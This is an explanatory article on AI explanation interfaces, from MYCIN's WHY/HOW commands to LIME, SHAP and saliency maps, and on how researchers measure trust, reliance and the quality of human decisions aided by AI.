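# How AI interfaces show reasoning and share control, and whether this improves human judgement

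## What these interfaces are and why they are built

The interface of an AI system is the part people see and handle, such as a screen with buttons or a car's steering wheel and pedals. Some interfaces only take a request and return a result. Others also show some of how the system reached the result, let the user change it, or divide the work between the user and the machine. Designers add these features for several reasons. One reason given across most of the field is that people who can see a system's reasoning will catch its errors and therefore make better decisions.

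Users of these interfaces can inspect an output, correct it, or share the decision or the controls with the system. A radiologist inspects an output when a program flags pneumonia on a chest X-ray and overlays a heat map whose warmest colours mark the regions that counted most towards the finding. A traveller corrects an output when a booking assistant lists its planned steps and the traveller removes a flight with too short a connection before paying. A driver shares control with a lane-keeping system when both turn the steering wheel, so the car's path depends on both. The three overlap in practice, since a user has to read a plan to edit it sensibly.

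The heat map and the list of steps are both exposed reasoning, which means anything an interface shows about how the system arrived at its output, accurate or not. A display can look like an account of the system's reasoning but have little to do with it.

### Predictive models, language models and agents

What an interface can show depends on the kind of system behind it. A predictive model takes a fixed kind of input, such as an X-ray or a loan application, and returns a label or a number. Engineers train it on past examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs agree with the known answers. A large model has millions of these internal numbers, and none of them corresponds to a reason that a person could read. A second algorithm therefore has to derive an explanation, such as a heat map, from the model.

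A language model continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next, adding one, and repeating the calculation. After training on very large amounts of writing, it can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code this way. It can also produce reasons in ordinary prose, either before the answer (a reasoning trace) or after it (an after-the-fact explanation). Both are easy to follow because they read like a person's account of their own thinking, but that resemblance is not evidence that they are true.

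An agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or browsing the web. Most agents today are built on a language model. An agent's mistake may do harm before anyone checks it, for example by deleting a file or sending a message, whereas a wrong prediction does harm only if somebody acts on it.

### From MYCIN to written reasoning

People have been asking programs for their reasons for about fifty years. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a research program to advise physicians on infections. It was an expert system, which means it drew its conclusions from explicit rules, in this case taken from medical specialists. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. MYCIN's developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE, which displayed the rule the program was using at that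 moment, written in the programming language LISP. The group saw that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY, made it repeatable, and added a companion called HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a 1977 paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues that was later revised as a book chapter, includes a consultation in which a physician uses the commands WHY and HOW. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY instead of answering. The program then shows the rule it is using. The organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. A second WHY brings up the next goal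 in the chain, the organism's identity, and the rule that leads to it. HOW works in the other direction. When the physician types it with the number of a line, the program shows the grounds for that line. For the finding about oxygen, it shows another rule, and for the gram stain, it shows "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered earlier.

The program could do this because it kept what Scott and colleagues call a history tree, a record of every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried, and why any had failed. The rule it displayed was the one it had run. Even so, physicians did not always get a good answer. The rules did not include the medical mechanisms connecting their conditions to their conclusions, which a student, unlike a specialist, could not fill in from memory. MYCIN's developers also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different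 things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before.

A separate tradition grew up around machines such as power plants and aircraft, where computers took over continuous control and the operator became a supervisor. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, define supervisory control as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Engineers grade such arrangements by levels of automation, according to how much the machine does alone. Sheridan and Hennessy acknowledge that little was known about the technology, and that industry and government were adopting it "whether or not the art and science of design are ready". They also observe that supervisory control takes manual work away from the operator but still depends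 on the operator's decisions and is vulnerable to errors in them, which applies well beyond power plants.

In the 1990s, programs known as interface agents brought the supervisor's role to office software. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two prototypes, one for sorting email and one for scheduling meetings, that learned by recording what a user did in each situation. When a new message arrived, the mail program found the most similar past cases and predicted the same action. Its confidence depended on how many similar cases supported the prediction and how close they were, compared with similar cases in which the user had done something else. The program suggested the action if its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, and acted without asking if it was above a higher "do-it" threshold. Users set both thresholds for each action and could require more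 confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles addressed the choice between acting and asking more generally.

These programs could explain a suggestion by pointing to the earlier cases behind it. A user could inspect the report of automated actions and reject one, and the program then stored the right action as a new example. Ben Shneiderman, a critic of this approach, had argued that a sophisticated, autonomous agent would leave users feeling that they had lost control and understanding. Partly for this reason, Maes and Kozierok started with an untrained program that learned slowly, which would give users time to work out how it made decisions.

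By the mid-2010s the most accurate systems were neural networks, which learn from data and contain no readable rules. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented a new research programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and gave "explainable AI" much of its present meaning. The slides list questions that a user of an opaque system cannot answer, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?". Gunning proposed that researchers train neural networks to learn features that people can understand, build models with a more readable structure from the start, or treat any existing model as a black box and infer a simpler, explainable model from its behaviour. The third approach departs from MYCIN's because the user reads an explanation of the simpler model, which may differ from the original. The programme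 ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, a web page by Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations four decades earlier.

The most recent of these interfaces are language models that write out their reasoning. Like MYCIN, they display a chain of steps that a user can read and dispute, though they can do so on almost any subject and in better English. MYCIN's developers programmed it to draw its conclusions from the rules it displayed. But a language model generates its reasoning trace and its answer by the same word-by-word process, and researchers have to test whether the reasoning actually led to the answer.

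### The argument in five premises

Gunning argues in his slides that explanation will be essential if users are to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, likewise want systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. Because both sources specify appropriate trust, an explanation that raised people's trust in good and bad outputs alike would not meet their goal.

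To get from "the user can see the reasoning" to "the user decides better", one needs at least five premises:

1. What the interface shows matches what produced the output.
2. What it shows looks different when the output is wrong.
3. Users will check it, because checking is worth the effort.
4. A correction takes effect.
5. The division of control leaves the user time and authority to act.

If any one of these fails, the argument fails, though showing an explanation might still help. An inaccurate explanation may happen to make someone more cautious, and a heat map may do some good just by reminding a radiologist that a machine made the finding. But then the benefit comes from something other than the system's reasoning, and a designer might get it more easily with a printed warning.

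Faithfulness is the match between what an interface displays and the process the system used. MYCIN was faithful by design, and Maes and Kozierok's mail program was more or less faithful too, because the past cases it could show were the ones it had used. This may be why faithfulness gets little discussion in the early literature. It became a pressing question once explanations came from a second algorithm or from a model's own prose.

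A faithful display can still be useless for catching errors. One image classifier, reported in 2017, had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that appeared on many horse pictures. A heat map highlighting the tag would reveal the problem immediately, and cases like this make the argument for such displays attractive. But if a model mistakes an old scar on the lung for pneumonia, even a perfectly accurate heat map highlights the lung, as it would if the finding were correct, so the radiologist can't tell from the map whether the model is right.

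Checking also takes time. A MYCIN user who wanted the whole chain of reasoning had to type WHY repeatedly, then HOW for each doubtful line, while a patient waited. A sensible user may skip the explanation if reading it takes as long as doing the task unaided, or if the system is nearly always right.

Correction was an early reason for building these interfaces. In 1973 Gorry, whose group at MIT was building a program for kidney disease, argued that a program must identify the steps and facts behind a deduction so that an expert could correct them. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's developers say his essay greatly influenced them. By 2016 correction had become a lower priority. In his slides, Gunning listed it under "Extra Credit" and wrote that an explanation should "(perhaps)" convey how to correct a mistake. Yet a user who spots an error but cannot make the system act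 on the objection learns only that something is about to go wrong.

The premise about time and authority comes from the engineering tradition. In *Automation*, Sheridan divides a supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. An explanation helps mainly with diagnosis, and a good diagnosis is little use to a driver who has half a second before hitting a barrier, or to a clerk whose employer penalises every override. Sheridan also counts "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways automation estranges people from their work, so a person may have formal authority but no longer use it.

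Exposure can be useful even if the premises don't hold every time, because catching some errors is better than catching none. But the more premises there are, the less likely they are all to hold. To use invented figures, if each of five premises holds in 80 per cent of cases, given that the ones before it hold, all five hold in 0.8⁵ of cases, or about a third. Users who look for errors will also see some in correct outputs. Suppose the system is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and the user repairs a fraction *c* of those errors but wrongly overturns a fraction *s* of the correct outputs. Compared with accepting everything, this changes the user's accuracy by *ec* − (1 − *e*)*s*. If the system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the user repairs a third of the errors, wrongly overturning just 4 per cent of the correct outputs is enough to cancel the gain.

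DARPA's plan allowed for this outcome. Gunning's evaluation slides state that explanations may contribute "positively or negatively" to the user's performance, and they list task performance separately from satisfaction, understanding and trust. A user can rate an explanation as clear and useful without making better decisions.

### Other aims of exposure

Explanations have purposes beyond catching errors in the case at hand. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five overlapping reasons for an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The last two can conflict with the others, because a persuasive explanation may convince people even when the advice is wrong. MYCIN's developers surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. This is strong evidence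 of what physicians wanted, but it doesn't show whether explanations would have helped them notice bad advice.

Explanations used for debugging serve a system's developers. Developers have more time than a physician at the bedside, can compare hundreds of cases, and can change the system itself, so an explanation that doesn't help a user with the next decision may still help them improve the system. Explanations used for learning may also take time to show a benefit. A student who works through a program's reasoning may do no better on the current case but do better a month later without the program. MYCIN's developers thought that users who felt they were learning something would be more likely to use the system again.

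A person contesting a decision may never use the interface. If a bank refuses someone a loan, she needs to know which facts counted against her before she can show that one of them is false. She has a claim to that information even if providing it doesn't make the bank's decisions more accurate overall.

Accountability concerns who answers for the result. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice, so MYCIN's developers concluded that they must understand why the advice is appropriate. A record of the reasoning also lets a hospital or court reconstruct what information the physician had when she decided. An experiment that measures only the accuracy of decisions does not capture these benefits.

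## How trust, reliance and judgement differ and how each is measured

To find out whether an explanation helped users, researchers can ask them how much they trust the system, count how often they follow its advice, or score their decisions. The same explanation can raise one of these measures and lower another, so a study that reports only one is easy to misread.

### Trust and reliance

The usual definitions come from research on autopilots and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system or another person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she could end up worse off. Reliance is behaviour, so a pilot who leaves the autopilot on relies on it whether or not she trusts it. Trust makes reliance more likely, but Lee and See point out that workload and confidence in one's own skill also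 affect what an operator does.

An operator may trust an automatic controller but still steer by hand because switching it on would take longer than the manoeuvre. A clerk may rely on a program she considers poor because her employer requires her to process claims with it. If the employer drops the rule, her reliance may fall suddenly while her trust stays the same. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

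Trust can also change without judgement changing. Suppose a hospital gives its triage program a cleaner layout and a more polite tone. The nurses then rate their trust in it higher, but accept and reject the same recommendations as before.

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them also collected ratings of trust, confidence, usefulness or similar. They conclude that such ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on the right advice. The ratings also do not closely track how much people rely on advice of any kind. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's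 recommendation, and accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation. Participants who made more use of the AI's explanations scored higher on the scale, and those who made more use of the underlying evidence scored lower. Sceptical people may look at evidence more, or looking at it may make people sceptical. In either case, a designer who aimed only for high trust scores could end up favouring users who check less.

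### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Lee and See begin with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Engineers call the first failure misuse and the second disuse. Research on AI advice uses the narrower terms over-reliance, for following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance, for rejecting it when it is right.

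A radiologist who becomes warier of all of an AI program's findings will follow fewer wrong ones (less over-reliance) but reject more right ones (more under-reliance). Counting only the wrong findings she follows would make this look like an improvement. If she instead learns that the program mistakes old scars for pneumonia, she can follow fewer wrong findings without rejecting more right ones.

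Automation bias is a tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for information. Raees and Papangelis mention it, along with complacency, as a reason people over-rely on systems they believe to be superior. It is a possible cause of over-reliance, but either can occur without the other. A doctor who studies an ambiguous scan carefully and then agrees with a program's wrong answer has over-relied without showing automation bias. A colleague who accepts the program's answers without opening the scans shows automation bias even on a day when the program makes no mistakes and no over-reliance can be recorded.

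### Counting agreement and changes of mind

The simplest measures of reliance are fractions, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out as follows:

- agreement fraction = decisions that match the system's ÷ all decisions
- switch fraction = decisions the user changed to match the system's ÷ decisions where the user's first answer differed from the system's

The agreement fraction, or agreement rate, includes cases in which the system had no influence, such as when a radiologist agrees with a finding she would have made anyway. The switch fraction excludes those cases, but researchers can compute it only if they collect each person's answer before showing the advice. Neither fraction depends on whether the advice was right.

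Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced a pair of ratios that do. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), an experiment on telling genuine reviews from deceptive ones, gives the terms of each:

- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the user corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice
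- relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that the user kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose that in 30 cases a user starts with a wrong answer and then gets correct advice, and she corrects her answer in 18 of them. Her RAIR is 18/30, or 0.6. In another 10 cases, she starts with a correct answer and then gets wrong advice, and she keeps her answer in 7 of them. Her RSR is 7/10, or 0.7.

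RAIR and RSR should be read together. If a user switches to the AI's answer at random in a fraction *q* of disagreements, her RAIR is *q* and her RSR is 1 − *q*, so they always add up to 1. A sum above 1 means that she switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. An explanation that raises RAIR and lowers RSR by a similar amount has probably just made people more willing to switch.

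*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples produced a RAIR 0.3 to 32.9 per cent higher than explanations based on features alone, but an RSR 1.0 to 24.6 per cent lower than no explanation. Because the intervals are wide and the comparison groups differ, it is unclear whether the gain outweighed the loss.

These ratios also leave out every case in which the user's first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong, which is sensible if the aim is to measure the influence of advice. An older scheme looks only at the advice and the final answer. When the user and the system make the same mistake, the older scheme counts it as over-reliance, as the comparison by Raees and Papangelis shows, while Schemmer and colleagues' scheme excludes it. Studies that use different schemes can therefore report different rates of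 over-reliance from identical behaviour.

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have neither the user's first answer nor a list of correct answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. When the chatbot had said something checkable, 28.7 per cent of replies asked for support or disputed the answer. A user who looked the claim up elsewhere and then carried on would count as accepting it, and a user who disputed a correct answer would count as scrutinising it. Biswas and Lin state that their labels identify visible acts, not whether users privately trusted an answer or checked it successfully.

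### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, separates two reasons for saying yes. A watcher may see the difference between a blip and noise, or may simply be inclined to say yes. The same mathematics applies to someone who accepts or rejects an AI's outputs. Let *H* be the share of right outputs the user accepts, and *F* the share of wrong outputs she accepts. Then:

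- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* gives the point on the standard bell curve below which a given share of the area lies, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. A *d′* of 0 means the user accepts wrong outputs as often as right ones. A negative *c* means she is biased towards accepting outputs. The formulas make the simplifying assumption that the user's impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal spread.

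In a hypothetical task of 100 yes/no cases, users who reject a wrong output automatically give the right answer. With explanations, they accept 90 per cent of right outputs, up from 80 per cent without them, and 80 per cent of wrong outputs, up from 60 per cent.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (*H*) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs accepted (*F*) | 60% | 80% |
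| Discrimination (*d′*) | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.55 | −1.06 |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 80 times | 72 | 76 |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 50 times | 60 | 55 |

If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, users without explanations accept 64 of the 80 right outputs and reject 8 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 72 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 72 right outputs and reject 4 wrong ones, which makes 76. The explanations led users to accept more outputs of both kinds and made them worse at telling right from wrong. Their accuracy still rose because most outputs were right, and users who accepted everything without reading it would have scored 80. A researcher who measured only accuracy would report that the explanations helped.

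Now suppose the AI is right only 50 times and users behave as before. They get 40 + 20 = 60 decisions right without explanations and 45 + 10 = 55 with them. Discrimination again falls from 0.59 to 0.44, because *d′* does not depend on how often the AI is right. The effect on accuracy does depend on this: if the AI is right in a fraction *p* of cases, explanations change accuracy by 0.1*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. An experimenter could therefore make the same change in behaviour look like a success or a failure by choosing a better or worse AI.

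Someone who can hardly tell good outputs from bad should defer to a system that is usually right. If the AI is right 80 times in 100, a user with a *d′* of 0.59 would get the most right by accepting nearly every output, and even then she would score barely more than 80. But telling her that the system is right 80 per cent of the time might persuade her to defer, without showing her any reasoning.

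Discrimination can also improve while reliance stays the same. Suppose an AI is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a user accepts 70 outputs at random, 49 of them right and 21 wrong. After some training she still accepts 70, but 63 are right and 7 are wrong. Her agreement rate stays at 70%, but her correct decisions, counting both right outputs accepted and wrong outputs rejected, rise from 58 to 86.

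*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the distinction matters in a study of real people, who received AI advice drawn from several kinds of data. The advice came either as one combined recommendation or broken down, with or without plain-language explanations. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice was combined and by 3.8 points when it was broken down. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

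### Human-AI synergy

None of these measures shows whether the person and the system should be working together at all. Human-AI synergy compares their joint performance with the better of the two alone:

synergy = joint performance − max(person alone, AI alone)

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference as Hedges' *g*. This measure divides the difference by the typical spread of scores, so researchers can combine studies that use different tasks. Synergy was negative on average in the meta-analysis the paper re-examines.

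In the 100-case example with an AI that is right 80 times, synergy can't be positive, since 72 and 76 are both below 80. With an AI that is right 50 times, synergy depends on how many cases users get right unaided. If that number is 58, synergy is +2 without explanations and −3 with them.

An AI can still help a person when synergy is negative. Someone who would score 65 alone and scores 76 with help has gained 11 points, even if the AI would have scored 80 by itself. The 4-point shortfall matters more where an organisation could let the AI decide alone than where the law or a sense of responsibility requires a person to decide.

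### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

Counting every accepted error as over-reliance can fault users for making the best decision available to them. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time and its user cannot tell when it is wrong, she should accept every answer, but she would still be counted as over-relying in 5 per cent of cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

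In their framework, each case comes with the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and the task is to choose between them. The reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two differ. People over-rely, in this sense, only if they choose the AI's answer more often than the ideal decision-maker would. Guo and colleagues then define four scores:

- the baseline, *R*₀: the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better
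- the benchmark, *R*: the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how the cases and both sets of answers relate to the truth, and picks the more promising answer each time
- the constrained benchmark, *R*ᵐ: the score of an ideal decision-maker who must choose the AI's answer as often as the real participants did, but is free to choose in which cases
- the observed score, *B*: what the participants achieved

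From these they calculate two kinds of loss:

- reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)
- discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

Suppose the baseline is 80, the benchmark 90, the constrained benchmark 88 and the observed score 82. Reliance loss is then 0.2 and discrimination loss is 0.6. Participants followed the AI slightly too often or too rarely, but most of the shortfall from the benchmark came from following it in the wrong cases.

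In this framework, an explanation derived from the case and the AI's answer adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who already uses all the information in both. It can help real people by making that information easier to use.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations brought no detectable improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused very little of their performance loss, nearly all of which was discrimination loss. If that is right, telling users to be more sceptical in general would hardly have helped them, but showing them where the AI tends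 to fail might have.

The method can also show that an experiment was unlikely to find synergy. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the participants' answers.

Measuring reliance may also change it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss, and a slightly higher discrimination loss, than those who saw it immediately. RAIR and RSR require a first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collect one, but users of most real systems don't give one.

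The benchmark is hard to estimate when almost every case in an experiment is unique, because researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right about similar cases. Guo and colleagues' main estimate treats the experiment's data as the whole truth, which gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight and makes the benchmark too high. They report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. Discrimination loss also does not separate misjudging the AI from misjudging oneself, though the two need different remedies.

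### Whether participants could have decided correctly

Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024, published in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*) that researchers may blame poor decisions on bias only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from what they told her. She needs to know what the options are, how the researchers will score them, and how the information on the screen relates to the truth. Many experiments did not give participants enough information to do this.

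Their example is an imaginary study of flight booking. Participants see the details of a flight, an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and a figure described as the model's confidence. They know that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and that each bad booking decision costs them half a dollar. Participants who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

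But the researchers never said how often flights are delayed. Suppose the AI is right about 80 per cent of delayed flights and 80 per cent of punctual ones. If 10 flights in 100 are delayed, it correctly predicts 8 delays and wrongly predicts 18, so only 31 per cent of its warnings are correct and a sensible participant would book anyway. If 50 in 100 are delayed, 80 per cent of its warnings are correct and the participant should not book. The confidence figure might have shown which choice was right, but its description doesn't make clear which probability it gives.

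Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their criterion applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Ten of the 39 (26 per cent) gave participants enough information, seven in every condition and three in only some. Another four reported too little to tell. Only seven of the 39 judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay.

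This undermines many claims that people are biased, but Hullman and colleagues accept causal comparisons from randomised experiments. If such an experiment finds that explanations raise acceptance of wrong outputs from 60 to 80 per cent, the explanations had that effect in that experiment, and a designer has reason to worry. However, the researchers cannot infer that participants reasoned badly, since the participants may have made a fair guess about something nobody told them. It is safest to define over-reliance as the number of wrong outputs people followed, without assuming why they followed them.

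The same caution applies to the discrimination loss defined by Guo and colleagues, who include Hullman and Hartline. Their ideal decision-maker knows how the AI's answers relate to the truth, but participants may not have known this. Part of the loss may therefore come from missing information, which careful thought could not have replaced.

Hullman and colleagues argue that people outside the laboratory have their own goals and beliefs, even if they rarely know how often flights are delayed or how often a program is wrong. Participants in an artificial task have to guess what the researchers want, and different guesses can look like bias. People in real jobs can also learn from results. Berger and colleagues re-examined a meta-analysis of 74 studies and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single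 session with no practice and about 30 cases. A radiologist who has used the same program for a year, and has seen later test results for many of its findings, may know a great deal about its errors that these participants had no chance to learn.

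## Visual explanations of predictions: how they are computed and whether they match the model

The argument for showing people a system's reasoning depends on the display matching what produced the output. For a neural network, the explanation comes from a second algorithm, which often runs the model on altered inputs or measures how sensitive the model's score is to each part of the input. All the common methods leave something out because they reduce a very large calculation to something a person can read.

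### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by any model without looking inside it. For a document or an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make a large number of copies, perhaps 5,000, each with a random selection of parts missing. In an image, the missing patches turn grey.
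3. Run the model on each copy and record its score.
4. Fit a weighted sum to those scores, using only a few of the parts and giving most influence to the copies that resemble the original.
5. Display the weights as bars, or as highlights on the input.

In step 4, the algorithm looks for the weighted sum *g* that makes this error small:

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

Here *z* is an altered copy, *f*(*z*) is the model's score for it, and π(*z*) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. A user learns which parts of the original raised or lowered its score, but the same parts may matter little to the model's other predictions.

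Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The classifier labelled 94 per cent of the test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheism group. A developer who saw this would know not to expect the same accuracy on messages from elsewhere.

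LIME can't explain some model behaviour. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, removing patches won't reveal this, since the tint is everywhere. And if the model's score changes in a complicated way even among close copies, no weighted sum will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the fit can be estimated and shown to the user, so an interface could show a warning next to a poor explanation.

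### SHAP

LIME's weights need not add up to the model's score. SHAP's do, because they follow a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the model's score as the payoff. The method starts from the average score when no feature is known, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. Since the changes can depend on the order, it averages them over all possible orders. For a feature *i* out of *n* features:

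φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the features in *S* are known.

Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income and debt. One applicant scores 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with only income, 0.20 with only debt, and 0.60 with both.

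| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 |
| Debt first | 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
| Average (SHAP score) | +0.30 | 0 |

The display shows a long bar for income and nothing for debt, although the model used both. Debt raised the score in one order and lowered it by the same amount in the other, so the display correctly shows its average effect as zero. The applicant would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model ignored her debt.

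This can happen in much larger models. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for any even number of yes/no features from four upwards, there are functions in which a relevant feature scores exactly 0 and an irrelevant one has a nonzero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones. Here, a feature is relevant if it appears in at least one minimal rule, meaning a set of facts that guarantees the output and from which no fact can be dropped. The proofs show that people can go wrong if they read the bars as a list of what the model needed. They don't reveal a mistake in SHAP's arithmetic, because SHAP averages contributions and was not designed to detect minimal rules. They also don't show how often this happens in models that people use.

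Most models can't run with a value missing, so when a feature is "not known", SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the resulting scores. The faster versions treat features as independent, so they may combine a very low income with a very large mortgage. The explanation then depends partly on the model's scores for people who could hardly exist. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable requirements, one of which is that the features' contributions add up. Their proof settles how to divide the score once the gaps are filled, but programmers can fill them in different ways and get different bars.

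### Saliency heat maps

A saliency heat map scores each pixel or small region by its importance to the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*, the rate at which the model's score *S* for a class changes as the pixel *x* changes slightly. It shows a doctor where small changes to the image would most affect the model's finding.

The gradient can be close to zero even for an important pixel. If the model already gives pneumonia a probability near 100%, slightly darkening one pixel will barely change it. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a blank image, fading in the real one, and adding up the gradients along the way. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image, which removes speckle. GradCAM works on a late layer of the network, where the image has become a coarse grid of detected patterns, and produces the soft blobs familiar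 from medical software. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while tracing the score back to the pixels, which gives crisp, attractive pictures.

All of these maps show where in an image the model responded, but not which feature it responded to. A highlighted patch at the edge of a lung may mean that the model responded to fluid, to a rib or to the contrast between the two.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

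A counterfactual display describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) matches this display to the question "How to?", meaning how to get a different result. An algorithm can find such a change by trying different feature values and keeping the smallest change that alters the decision.

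Suppose the bank approves scores of 0.55 and above, so the applicant with 0.60 gets her loan. Her score averages 0.50 when the algorithm replaces her debt with other people's, so the bank would have refused her with at least some of those debts. A counterfactual could therefore name debt even though SHAP scored it at zero, and neither display would be wrong. There are usually many counterfactuals for one decision, and the applicant sees only those the designer's algorithm selects. The algorithm may select a change she can't make, such as being ten years older. A counterfactual also doesn't show how heavily the model weighed the facts that stayed the same.

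Example-based displays, which Haag matches to the question "What else?", show past cases that resemble the current one and had a similar outcome. A dermatologist might see five earlier photographs of moles beside the new one. Unlike Maes and Kozierok's mail program, a neural network doesn't look up past cases when it makes a prediction. A separate search finds the similar cases afterwards, and which ones it finds depends on how the programmer measures similarity. The photographs can help the dermatologist judge whether the label is plausible, but they don't show which shared feature led the model to it.

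### Tests with randomised models

If a heat map reflects what a model has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomizing the weights of trained image classifiers, one layer after another from the output backwards. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation, and a version of GradCAM combined with it, produced nearly the same map however much of the network was random.

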